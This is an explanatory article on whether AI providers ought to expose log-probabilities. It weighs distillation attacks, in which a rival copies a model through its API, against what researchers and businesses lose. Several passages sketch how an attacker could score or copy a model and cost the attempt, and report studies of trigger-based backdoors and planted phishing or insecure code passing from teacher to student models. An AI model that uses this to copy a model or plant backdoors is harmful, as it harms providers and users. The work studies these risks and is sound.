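A student trained only on the teacher's text is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. If it makes an error on 1% of tokens, it will finish a 200-token solution without an error only 13% of the time. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it, so the student learns which tokens the teacher considers more likely at each position.

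Two methods from 2024, GKD and MiniLLM, use this approach. According to Nie and colleagues, GKD introduced it to make training more like actual use. MiniLLM also reversed the KL divergence, because the usual direction led students to overestimate some probabilities. The reverse divergence averages ln(q/p) over the student's tokens rather than the teacher's, where q is the student's probability for a token and p is the teacher's. If q is 0.1 and p is 0.0001, the token adds 0.69 to the reverse divergence but almost nothing to the usual one, so only the reverse strongly discourages the student from writing tokens that the teacher would avoid.

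To calculate the reverse divergence, the attacker needs the teacher's log-probabilities for tokens that the student chose. OpenAI no longer returns log-probabilities for supplied text. But if a service returns them for generated text and will continue a partial answer, the attacker could send a separate request for each position. Scoring a 500-token answer to a 100-token prompt this way would cost about 7 cents at GPT-4.1 mini's 2025 prices, while having the model write an answer of that length would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Some of the student's tokens would probably still fall outside the top 20 that the service returns.

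An attacker without log-probabilities can partly replace them with sampled text. Having the teacher write one next token at each position in the student's answer gives a gradient for the usual KL divergence that is correct on average, but it takes one request per position. Asking the teacher to grade or correct the whole answer takes fewer requests, but a grade doesn't show which tokens were wrong.

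On-policy methods can improve a student, and Kim and colleagues reported further gains when they combined them with their training loss. Ghita, Desai and Boier left these methods out of *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), partly because they would have needed much more computation. But a capability can be copied without them. Nie and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers passed its abilities to other models by training them on its written reasoning, without logits.

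### The same text with and without logits

The most direct way to measure what logits add is to train two students on the same teacher-written text and give only one of them the logits. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inherited or Learned?*, a study of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. They trained teachers to refuse any request containing the string "tq". Each teacher then answered 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

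The researchers trained one student on the answers and the teacher's logits, and a second on the answers alone. They trained a third without a teacher on the same prompts, using the fixed refusal as the answer to prompts with the trigger "tq" and human-written answers for the rest. They then measured how much more often each student refused after "tq" than after six other two-letter strings. A score of 1 would mean that the student always refused after "tq" and never after the others.

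| Teacher and student | Position of trigger | No teacher | Text only | Text and logits | Share of the gap that text closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion to 0.5 billion parameters | End of the request | 0.013 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 77% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion to 1 billion parameters | Random | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.190 | 49% |

Text alone therefore produced about half to three-quarters of the combined effect. The advantage of logits ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 across the three Qwen runs, and the smallest could be due to chance. The researchers tested text-only students only in these two conditions, where the teacher made a difference. With the trigger at the end of the request, the Llama student learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher (0.886) as with one (0.910).

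The advantage of teacher-written text came entirely from the 2,850 ordinary answers, since the text-only and no-teacher students saw identical refusals. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a teacher's style is easier for a student to learn than human writing, which leaves more of the student's capacity for the backdoor. Noise should matter most with so few examples, so the logits might add less in a larger campaign. A backdoor is also a very narrow behaviour, so a useful skill might depend on the logits more or less than the backdoor did.

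Chaudhari and colleagues also found that planted behaviour passed from teacher to student through both text-based and logit-based distillation. They added training examples that taught the teacher to insert advertisements, phishing links or insecure code. In one test, 25 such examples biased 69.4% of the teacher's answers on the chosen task and 76.9% of the student's.

Ghita and colleagues compared training on text with training on logits for sorting financial headlines into 35 categories. The comparison does not isolate the effect of logits, because the text-trained students also differed in adjusting only small added matrices (a method called LoRA). Training on the teacher's reasoning, rather than only its final labels, had a clearer effect. The researchers made the students by removing parts of the teacher, which damaged their general knowledge. Training on reasoning restored some of that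 knowledge, but training on labels alone did not, whether the students learned from text or logits.

### Copying a skill in mathematics and programming

Nie and colleagues also tested whether a student could acquire a skill that a company had added to a public model. Their teacher was the maths-trained Qwen3-0.6B from their top-k measurements. That training had raised its accuracy on test questions from 4.0% to 44.6%. The student started from the original model, and the researchers measured how much of the 40.6-point gain it recovered. A student with 26.9% accuracy, for example, has recovered 22.9 points, or 56% of the gain.

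| Teacher's output | Training text | Accuracy | Skill recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wikipedia articles | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-k scores, naive training | Wikipedia articles | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Top-k scores, method that best matched the distribution | Wikipedia articles | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Full logits | Wikipedia articles | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Top-k scores | Maths questions | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full logits | Maths questions | 26.9% | 56.5% |
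| Written solutions | Maths questions and solutions | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| Written solutions and logits | Maths questions, solutions and Wikipedia articles | 45.7% | 102.6% |

The student recovered nearly all of the skill from 2,000 written solutions. If each solution took 256 tokens, the set would cost about 90 cents at GPT-4.1 mini's prices. Training on top-k scores for maths questions helped little more than training on Wikipedia with no teacher.

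The text and logits in this comparison come from different positions. In the rows with only scores or logits, the teacher predicted the next token in a question or a Wikipedia article and never wrote a solution, so the student had no solutions to learn from. An API that returns log-probabilities for generated text would provide both the solutions and the log-probabilities for their tokens. The gap between 11.8% and 96.1% therefore mainly shows the value of training on solutions. It doesn't show that text teaches more than log-probabilities for the same solution, a claim that would contradict the three-token calculation.

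A student trained on the teacher's full logits for the questions alone still recovered more than half of the skill. Their shared starting point may explain this, because matching the teacher's logits can move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's training did. Sumit and colleagues cite research in which a teacher passed traits to a student through outputs unrelated to those traits when both had the same base model. An attacker with a different base model might recover much less.

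Only the last two rows show what logits add to written solutions. The gain is small, at 2.7 points of accuracy, or about 13 of the 500 test questions. The student in the last row also trained on Wikipedia articles, so the gain may not come from the logits. Nie and colleagues considered that student's result indistinguishable from full recovery.

How closely a student matched the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text poorly predicted how much of the skill it recovered. The student trained on top-k scores for maths questions had a KL divergence of 0.016 from the teacher on Wikipedia text but recovered only 11.8% of the skill. The student trained on solutions had a divergence of 0.48 and recovered 96.1%.

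The same experiment with short programming problems gave a different pattern. The teacher solved 29.0% of them, up from 2.0% for the original model. Students trained on top-20 scores recovered 46.3% of that gain, those trained on full logits recovered 44.4%, and those trained on written programs recovered 100%. The difference between top-20 scores and full logits was not measurable. Nie and colleagues suggest that maths depends more on seeing the steps of a solution. These results are rough because the test had only 200 problems and the share recovered from top-20 scores varied by about 8 points between runs.

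All of these skill measurements come from one small model family, with a student the same size as its teacher. The researchers also tried a larger Qwen teacher with 1.7 billion parameters, but measured only how well the student matched the teacher's probabilities on Wikipedia text. Top-k scores no longer helped, but full logits reduced the KL divergence from 0.559 to 0.512.

### Large-scale distillation through public APIs

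In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. The table combines details from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

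| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, and censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning in agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

Claude's API doesn't return log-probabilities, so the companies could have collected only the text Claude wrote. Some prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and Anthropic reported that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Without log-probabilities, a developer can substitute for on-policy scoring by having Claude grade a student model's answers and using the grades as rewards in training. The grading requests resemble this method.

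Later campaigns were larger. WDEZ, a local station, reported that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report named Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among seven China-based labs, and linked the largest campaign to Alibaba. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary on a news aggregator, reports that this campaign involved 151 million exchanges and targeted Claude's chain-of-thought reasoning. It also reports that some attackers bought users' transcripts from resellers. Transcripts normally contain no log-probabilities, so these attackers evidently considered text alone worth paying for.

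These figures come from Anthropic, which attributed the February campaigns using evidence such as IP addresses and request metadata. They indicate how much text the companies may have collected, not how much their models improved. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of similar copying in 2025. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI never explained the accusation in detail, so it is unclear whether the alleged copying involved log-probabilities, which OpenAI's chat API offered at the time.

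Withholding log-probabilities would do little to stop campaigns of this size, because much of the noise from sampling averages out over millions of answers. Text also works with any student, whereas log-probabilities are awkward to use when the two models divide text into tokens differently. If the teacher treats "foxes" as one token and the student as two, their probabilities don't correspond directly. Kim and colleagues assumed a shared vocabulary, and Sumit and colleagues had to leave out 64 entries that only one of their two Gemma models had.

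The restriction matters more to an attacker with a small query budget and a student that shares the target model's tokenizer. That attacker has to buy more text and loses the most direct form of on-policy scoring. Hiding the model's written reasoning would probably be a greater obstacle, because the student learned its maths skill from worked solutions.

In October 2026, Anthropic cited early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Claude's API already withheld log-probabilities, so that restriction can't account for the drop.

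## What do legitimate users lose when scores are restricted?

Many legitimate customers use confidence scores to decide which answers to trust, so they may lose more from restrictions than a company that distils a rival's model. Such a company trains on millions of the model's answers and has little need for log-probabilities.

A payment company might have a classifier score each payment for fraud, then block the highest scores, approve the lowest and send the doubtful ones to a person. The right cut-offs depend on what mistakes cost. If a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the company should flag a payment with fraud score p whenever 9p is greater than 1 − p, that is, whenever p is above 0.1. A label-only API applies the same threshold for every customer, usually 0.5, and doesn't show which cases were close.

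Rounding scores to two decimals hardly affects a threshold of 0.1, but it rules out thresholds above 0.995, because all scores above that become 1.00. A company that handles millions of payments a day might well need to tell 0.996 from 0.9999.

### Calibration error and log loss

A threshold of 0.1 makes sense only if about one in ten payments with that score really is fraudulent. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier falls short of this. The tester sorts predictions into bins by their top score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers:

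ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the score the classifier gave to the true class. It heavily penalizes a classifier for giving the true class a score near zero.

Suppose a classifier gets four of five photographs right and takes the fifth, a horse, for a fox.

| Photograph | Top score | Correct? | Score of the true class | True class, two decimals |
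|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9312 | Yes | 0.9312 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.9174 | Yes | 0.9174 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.6231 | Yes | 0.6231 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.5846 | Yes | 0.5846 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.6128 | No | 0.0042 | 0.00 |

With one bin for top scores above 0.75 and another for the rest, the ECE is 6.6% with the full scores and 6.8% with scores rounded to two decimals. The log loss is 1.33 with the full scores but infinite with the rounded ones, because rounding turns a correct answer's score into zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The tester can replace the zero with a small number, but the log loss then depends on the number chosen. It is 1.30 with 0.005 and 2.08 with 0.0001.

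Labels alone can show that a classifier was right 80% of the time, but they aren't enough to calculate expected calibration error (ECE) or log loss. Adding the top-ranked class's score is enough for ECE, but log loss needs the true class's score, however low it ranks.

### Which scores language-model research needs

The same distinction matters for language models. Someone who wants to know how confident a model is in a one-word answer needs the scores of that word and the main alternatives. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had used log-probabilities this way to judge answers based on retrieved documents, but lost access to them after switching from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini.

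In some multiple-choice tests, the model answers with a letter, and the tester needs only the scores of the letters, which are usually among the highest. In others, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each option. This requires scores for text the tester supplies, which OpenAI stopped returning in 2023. Researchers also use such scores to compare a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) extends this approach to other kinds of judgement, and notes that repeated sampling would be less efficient than measuring log-probabilities in a single pass.

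Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, also needs a score for every token:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_n) / n)

If the probabilities of four tokens are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If the last token is missing from the reported list, its probability might be 0.01 or one in a billion. The perplexity would be 9 in the first case and 503 in the second.

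Tests for contamination, which check whether a model has trained on particular texts such as exam questions, often use the same kind of scores. A closely related provenance test by Kuditipudi and colleagues looks for traces of the order of the training data. With full scores, it revealed an apparent error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, an open model that researchers often use to study training. Its developers say they trained it on a data set without duplicates, but the test strongly suggested that they had used the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

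| Use | Scores needed | Is a top-20 list enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a one-word answer | The answer and its main rivals | Yes |
| Multiple choice by letter | Each letter | Nearly always |
| Probabilities of a set of permitted answers | Each permitted answer | Only if the likely ones fit on the list |
| Entropy (how spread out the distribution is) | The whole vocabulary | No, but it gives limits |
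| Multiple choice by full text, sentence pairs | Every token of the supplied options | No |
| Perplexity, many contamination tests | Every token of the supplied text | No |
| Detecting changes to a model | A few top tokens | Yes |

Some tools fall between these categories. The watermark detector in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) uses the 40 most likely tokens, but commercial APIs often return at most 20. *LLMbench* (2026) describes a program for comparing models' writing closely. Its central feature, a display of token probabilities, works for only some of the models it can compare.

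### Studies that worked around a short list

The harm a short list of log-probabilities does to a study depends on how many answers are plausible. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had models play 100 characters and rate 30 moral questions from 0 to 5. OpenAI's API returned only the top 20 tokens, which sometimes left out one of the six digits. The researchers gave missing digits the lowest log-probability on the list, then repeated the analysis with a probability of zero. Their measure of rating stability changed by less than 0.004, so the missing digits made almost no difference.

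*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether a pre-filled number attracted probability when models chose a number from 0 to 30 in games about sharing resources. There were 31 possible answers, but the researchers could see log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. When the valid answers among those five had a total probability below 0.90, they excluded the result from any analysis that needed the full distribution. This rule is cautious, but it tends to remove cases in which a model spreads its choices widely, so the remaining results may make models look more decisive than they are. The researchers also left out Claude and Gemini because they couldn't get log-probabilities for them.

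When an API restricts which log-probabilities it returns, an answer can be missing even for a yes-or-no question. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) needed scores for tokens the researchers supplied, but the closed APIs didn't return them. As a weaker check, the researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini yes-or-no questions and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Under one wording of the question, they had to exclude five GPT-4o-mini results because one of the two words wasn't in the list the API returned.

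*Certain but not Probable?* measured entropy by treating all the hidden tokens as a single token called "other", which, according to the paper, should make the estimates slightly too low. The error can be large. For the earlier list of five probabilities that leaves 0.07 hidden, this method gives 1.73 bits, but the true entropy could be anywhere from 1.87 to 2.89 bits. The error didn't matter for the paper's main finding. When asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, which limits the entropy to less than 1 bit however the rest is divided, compared with 2.58 bits for a fair die.

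### Detecting silent changes

Customers also use scores to check that a provider is still serving the same model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to recognize prime numbers. Results changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023, so an experiment on the March version of either model is weak evidence about the June version.

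Chauvin and colleagues monitored APIs by comparing each token's average log-probability in two groups of answers. Their statistic is the average size of the differences. If the average for "fox" moved from −0.47 to −0.52 and the average for "dog" from −1.42 to −1.33, the statistic would be (0.05 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.07.

Log-probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so some difference is normal. To judge whether 0.07 is unusual, the tester pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.07 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed. When a token is missing from one answer's list, the method gives it the lowest log-probability on that list.

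Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by training them slightly further, removing weights or adding noise. They compared their method with two that use only the model's text output. One compares accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other compares the wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts. In the table, AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

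| | One-token log-probabilities | Algebra questions | Comparing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.670 |
| Share of weights removed before the test reliably noticed | 1/1,024 or less | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Cost of hourly monitoring for a year | $0.14 | $332 | $146 |

The difference in AUC between log-probabilities and algebra questions could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. The difference in cost is clear. Even with the 16-token output minimum that OpenAI introduced for GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, a year of monitoring would cost only about $1.70 at the prices the researchers used. All three methods performed poorly at detecting LoRA training, which changes the weights very little.

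Nobody outside the providers can confirm the 37 suspected changes that the researchers found in real services. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open models, whose users might have assumed they knew exactly what they were getting because the weights were published.

### Asking the model how confident it is

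The easiest substitute for a withheld score is to ask the model to state its confidence. Researchers long advised against this because models tended to be overconfident and to favour round numbers. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argues that this advice is out of date for newer models.

Hsiao had ten models judge whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources and state their confidence from 0 to 100. An improved prompt included a warning that the model had been overconfident before and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding. The calibration error below is expected calibration error (ECE), computed with the same number of predictions in each bin.

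| Model | Calibration error, basic prompt | Calibration error, improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The method takes one request, though the model has to write out both arguments. On average, the improved prompt lowered the accuracy of the older models by 1.8 percentage points and raised that of the newer models by 0.7. Most of the reduction in calibration error came from the warning about overconfidence.

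Hsiao compared stated confidence with log-probabilities in a test on summaries, separate from these figures. The test used four GPT models and a method called G-Eval, which turns log-probabilities into an average rating. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 4 and 0.4 to a rating of 3, the result is 3.6. On questions where human judges disagreed, stated confidence did better than G-Eval on the two GPT-5 models, but worse on the older ones. However, OpenAI cut the number of tokens it returns log-probabilities for from 20 to five between these generations, which may have made G-Eval worse. Four models from one company are also too few to show which method is better in general.

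Log-probabilities did better in an earlier comparison. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini how likely various claims were. They averaged either the percentages from five answers or the five most likely percentages for a single answer, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. A broader claim should get a higher probability than a narrower one that it includes.

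| Model and comparison | Stated percentages | Weighted by log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, narrower claim rated lower | 62.7% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, broader claim rated higher | 77.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o, narrower claim rated lower | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, broader claim rated higher | 74% | 83% |

Part of this advantage may come from ties, which the researchers counted as mistakes. Stated percentages are often round numbers, so they tie more often than weighted averages, which are rarely equal. Neither method was clearly better on another test, which checked whether the probabilities of a claim and its opposite added up to 100%.

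Michaelov and colleagues make a more basic objection: a model can't read its own output probabilities, so the percentage it writes may not match them. This doesn't matter to a company deciding which answers a person should check, as long as wrong answers tend to get low percentages. But researchers studying the distribution itself can't substitute stated percentages for the actual probabilities.

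### Asking the same question repeatedly

If a model gives the same answer every time, it is probably more confident than if its answers vary. Costa and colleagues found that results from 50 repeated answers per question agreed well with those from log-probabilities. Their main comparison, which included models without log-probabilities, used ten answers per question, so it needed 30,000 requests per model instead of 3,000.

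A small number of samples gives only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer. If all five of five samples match, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model gives that answer at least 55% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tests how well various methods predict whether a model will click the wrong place on a screen, using five samples for each instruction. The main results leave out one method based on the spread of the clicks because it needs more than five samples.

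For reasoning models, repeated answers can measure confidence better than log-probabilities. Suppose half of a model's chains of reasoning lead to A and half to B, and the model gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99 each time. The log-probability suggests near certainty, while repeated answers show that the model is evenly split. The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. In the die rolls in *Certain but not Probable?*, DeepSeek answered "4" all ten times, although the probability it reported for its answer averaged about 0.3 with one wording of the prompt and 0.6 with the other. Ten identical answers would be extremely unlikely if the service had sampled from those probabilities. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

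The best substitute for log-probabilities varies by model. Kumar and colleagues tested eight substitutes on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one set of screenshots, Gemini's stated confidence predicted its mistakes with an AUC of 0.966, but almost all of its scores were 0 or 1, so a customer couldn't use them to set a threshold in between. On a harder set, stated confidence was still the best method for Gemini, with an AUC of 0.856, but another method did better for GPT and Claude.

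### Using an open model instead

Researchers can avoid the restrictions by running an open model themselves. They get every token's score, can score any text, and know that the model won't change. The extra requirements are mainly hardware and the time to set it up. Michaelov and colleagues recommend open models for most research that aims to explain or compare how language models behave. They consider a closed model enough to show that something is possible, or to generate solutions that someone can check.

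An open model isn't always less capable than a closed one. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, POINTS-GUI-G-8B, a small open model specialized for clicking, was more accurate than all three closed models on three of the four data sets and nearly as accurate as the best of them on the fourth.

Results from open models may not apply to closed ones, though. Kumar and colleagues ranked the eight methods by how well they predicted mistakes, first on open models and then on closed ones. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.08, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. A company that uses a closed model would have to test the methods again on that model. Users also can't use an open model to find out whether a closed service has changed or what it was trained on.

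### Possible compromises

A provider could give everyone less detailed scores, as OpenAI did in 2024, although Finlayson and colleagues preferred to keep the fuller API. A short list of scores is enough for most thresholds, letter-based tests and change detection. A provider that wants to round a classifier's scores could round their logarithms instead. The horse's score would then appear as a logarithm of −5.47 instead of a score of zero, and the log loss would be off by at most 0.005. None of this would help researchers who need scores for text they supply.

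Chauvin and colleagues hope that customers will demand log-probabilities, especially from companies that host open models. The argument is strongest for these companies because anyone can already download the weights, so there is no secret model to protect. Log-probabilities could also reveal that a host had switched to cheaper, less precise arithmetic, which customers have good reason to want to know.

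Giving vetted researchers full scores would let them measure perplexity and run many contamination tests again, without giving everyone the same access. Michaelov and colleagues ask for related changes, including fixed versions that stay available and access to the language model without the hidden prompts and filters around it. Such a programme would be less useful for oversight, because the provider would choose who could check its model and might give researchers a different version from the one it sold. Chauvin and colleagues warn that a provider could already recognize monitoring requests and answer only those consistently. Separate access for researchers would make this easier.

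Limiting the number of scored answers would hinder the largest attacks while leaving room for most research, which needs far fewer. Hourly monitoring takes 8,760 requests a year, and Costa and colleagues needed 3,000 per model, while finding the hidden dimension of a model like babbage took about 1.1 million. But an attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts, as with the limit on logit-bias requests that Carlini and colleagues proposed. A limit would also obstruct some honest work, since Kuditipudi and colleagues scored 5 million tokens for each test of an OLMo model.

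Providers have reasons to refuse all three. Log-probabilities seemed harmless until researchers combined them with logit bias, and the next attack might combine them with another setting. Removing them is simpler than predicting which combinations are safe. But the last-layer attacks are a weaker reason to withhold a list of log-probabilities if users can't choose which tokens it includes.

Providers also have a competitive reason to restrict scores, which reveal changes and technical choices they may not want to disclose. Michaelov and colleagues attribute much of the secrecy around commercial models to efforts to preserve competitive advantages. A user replying in the OpenAI forum thread suggested, without giving evidence, that the company stopped returning log-probabilities partly because it had to hide information about special tokens. For reasoning models, a provider could also fairly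 argue that the final answer's log-probability is a poor guide to the answer's reliability. That weakens the case for using it as a confidence score, but not for using it to detect changes.
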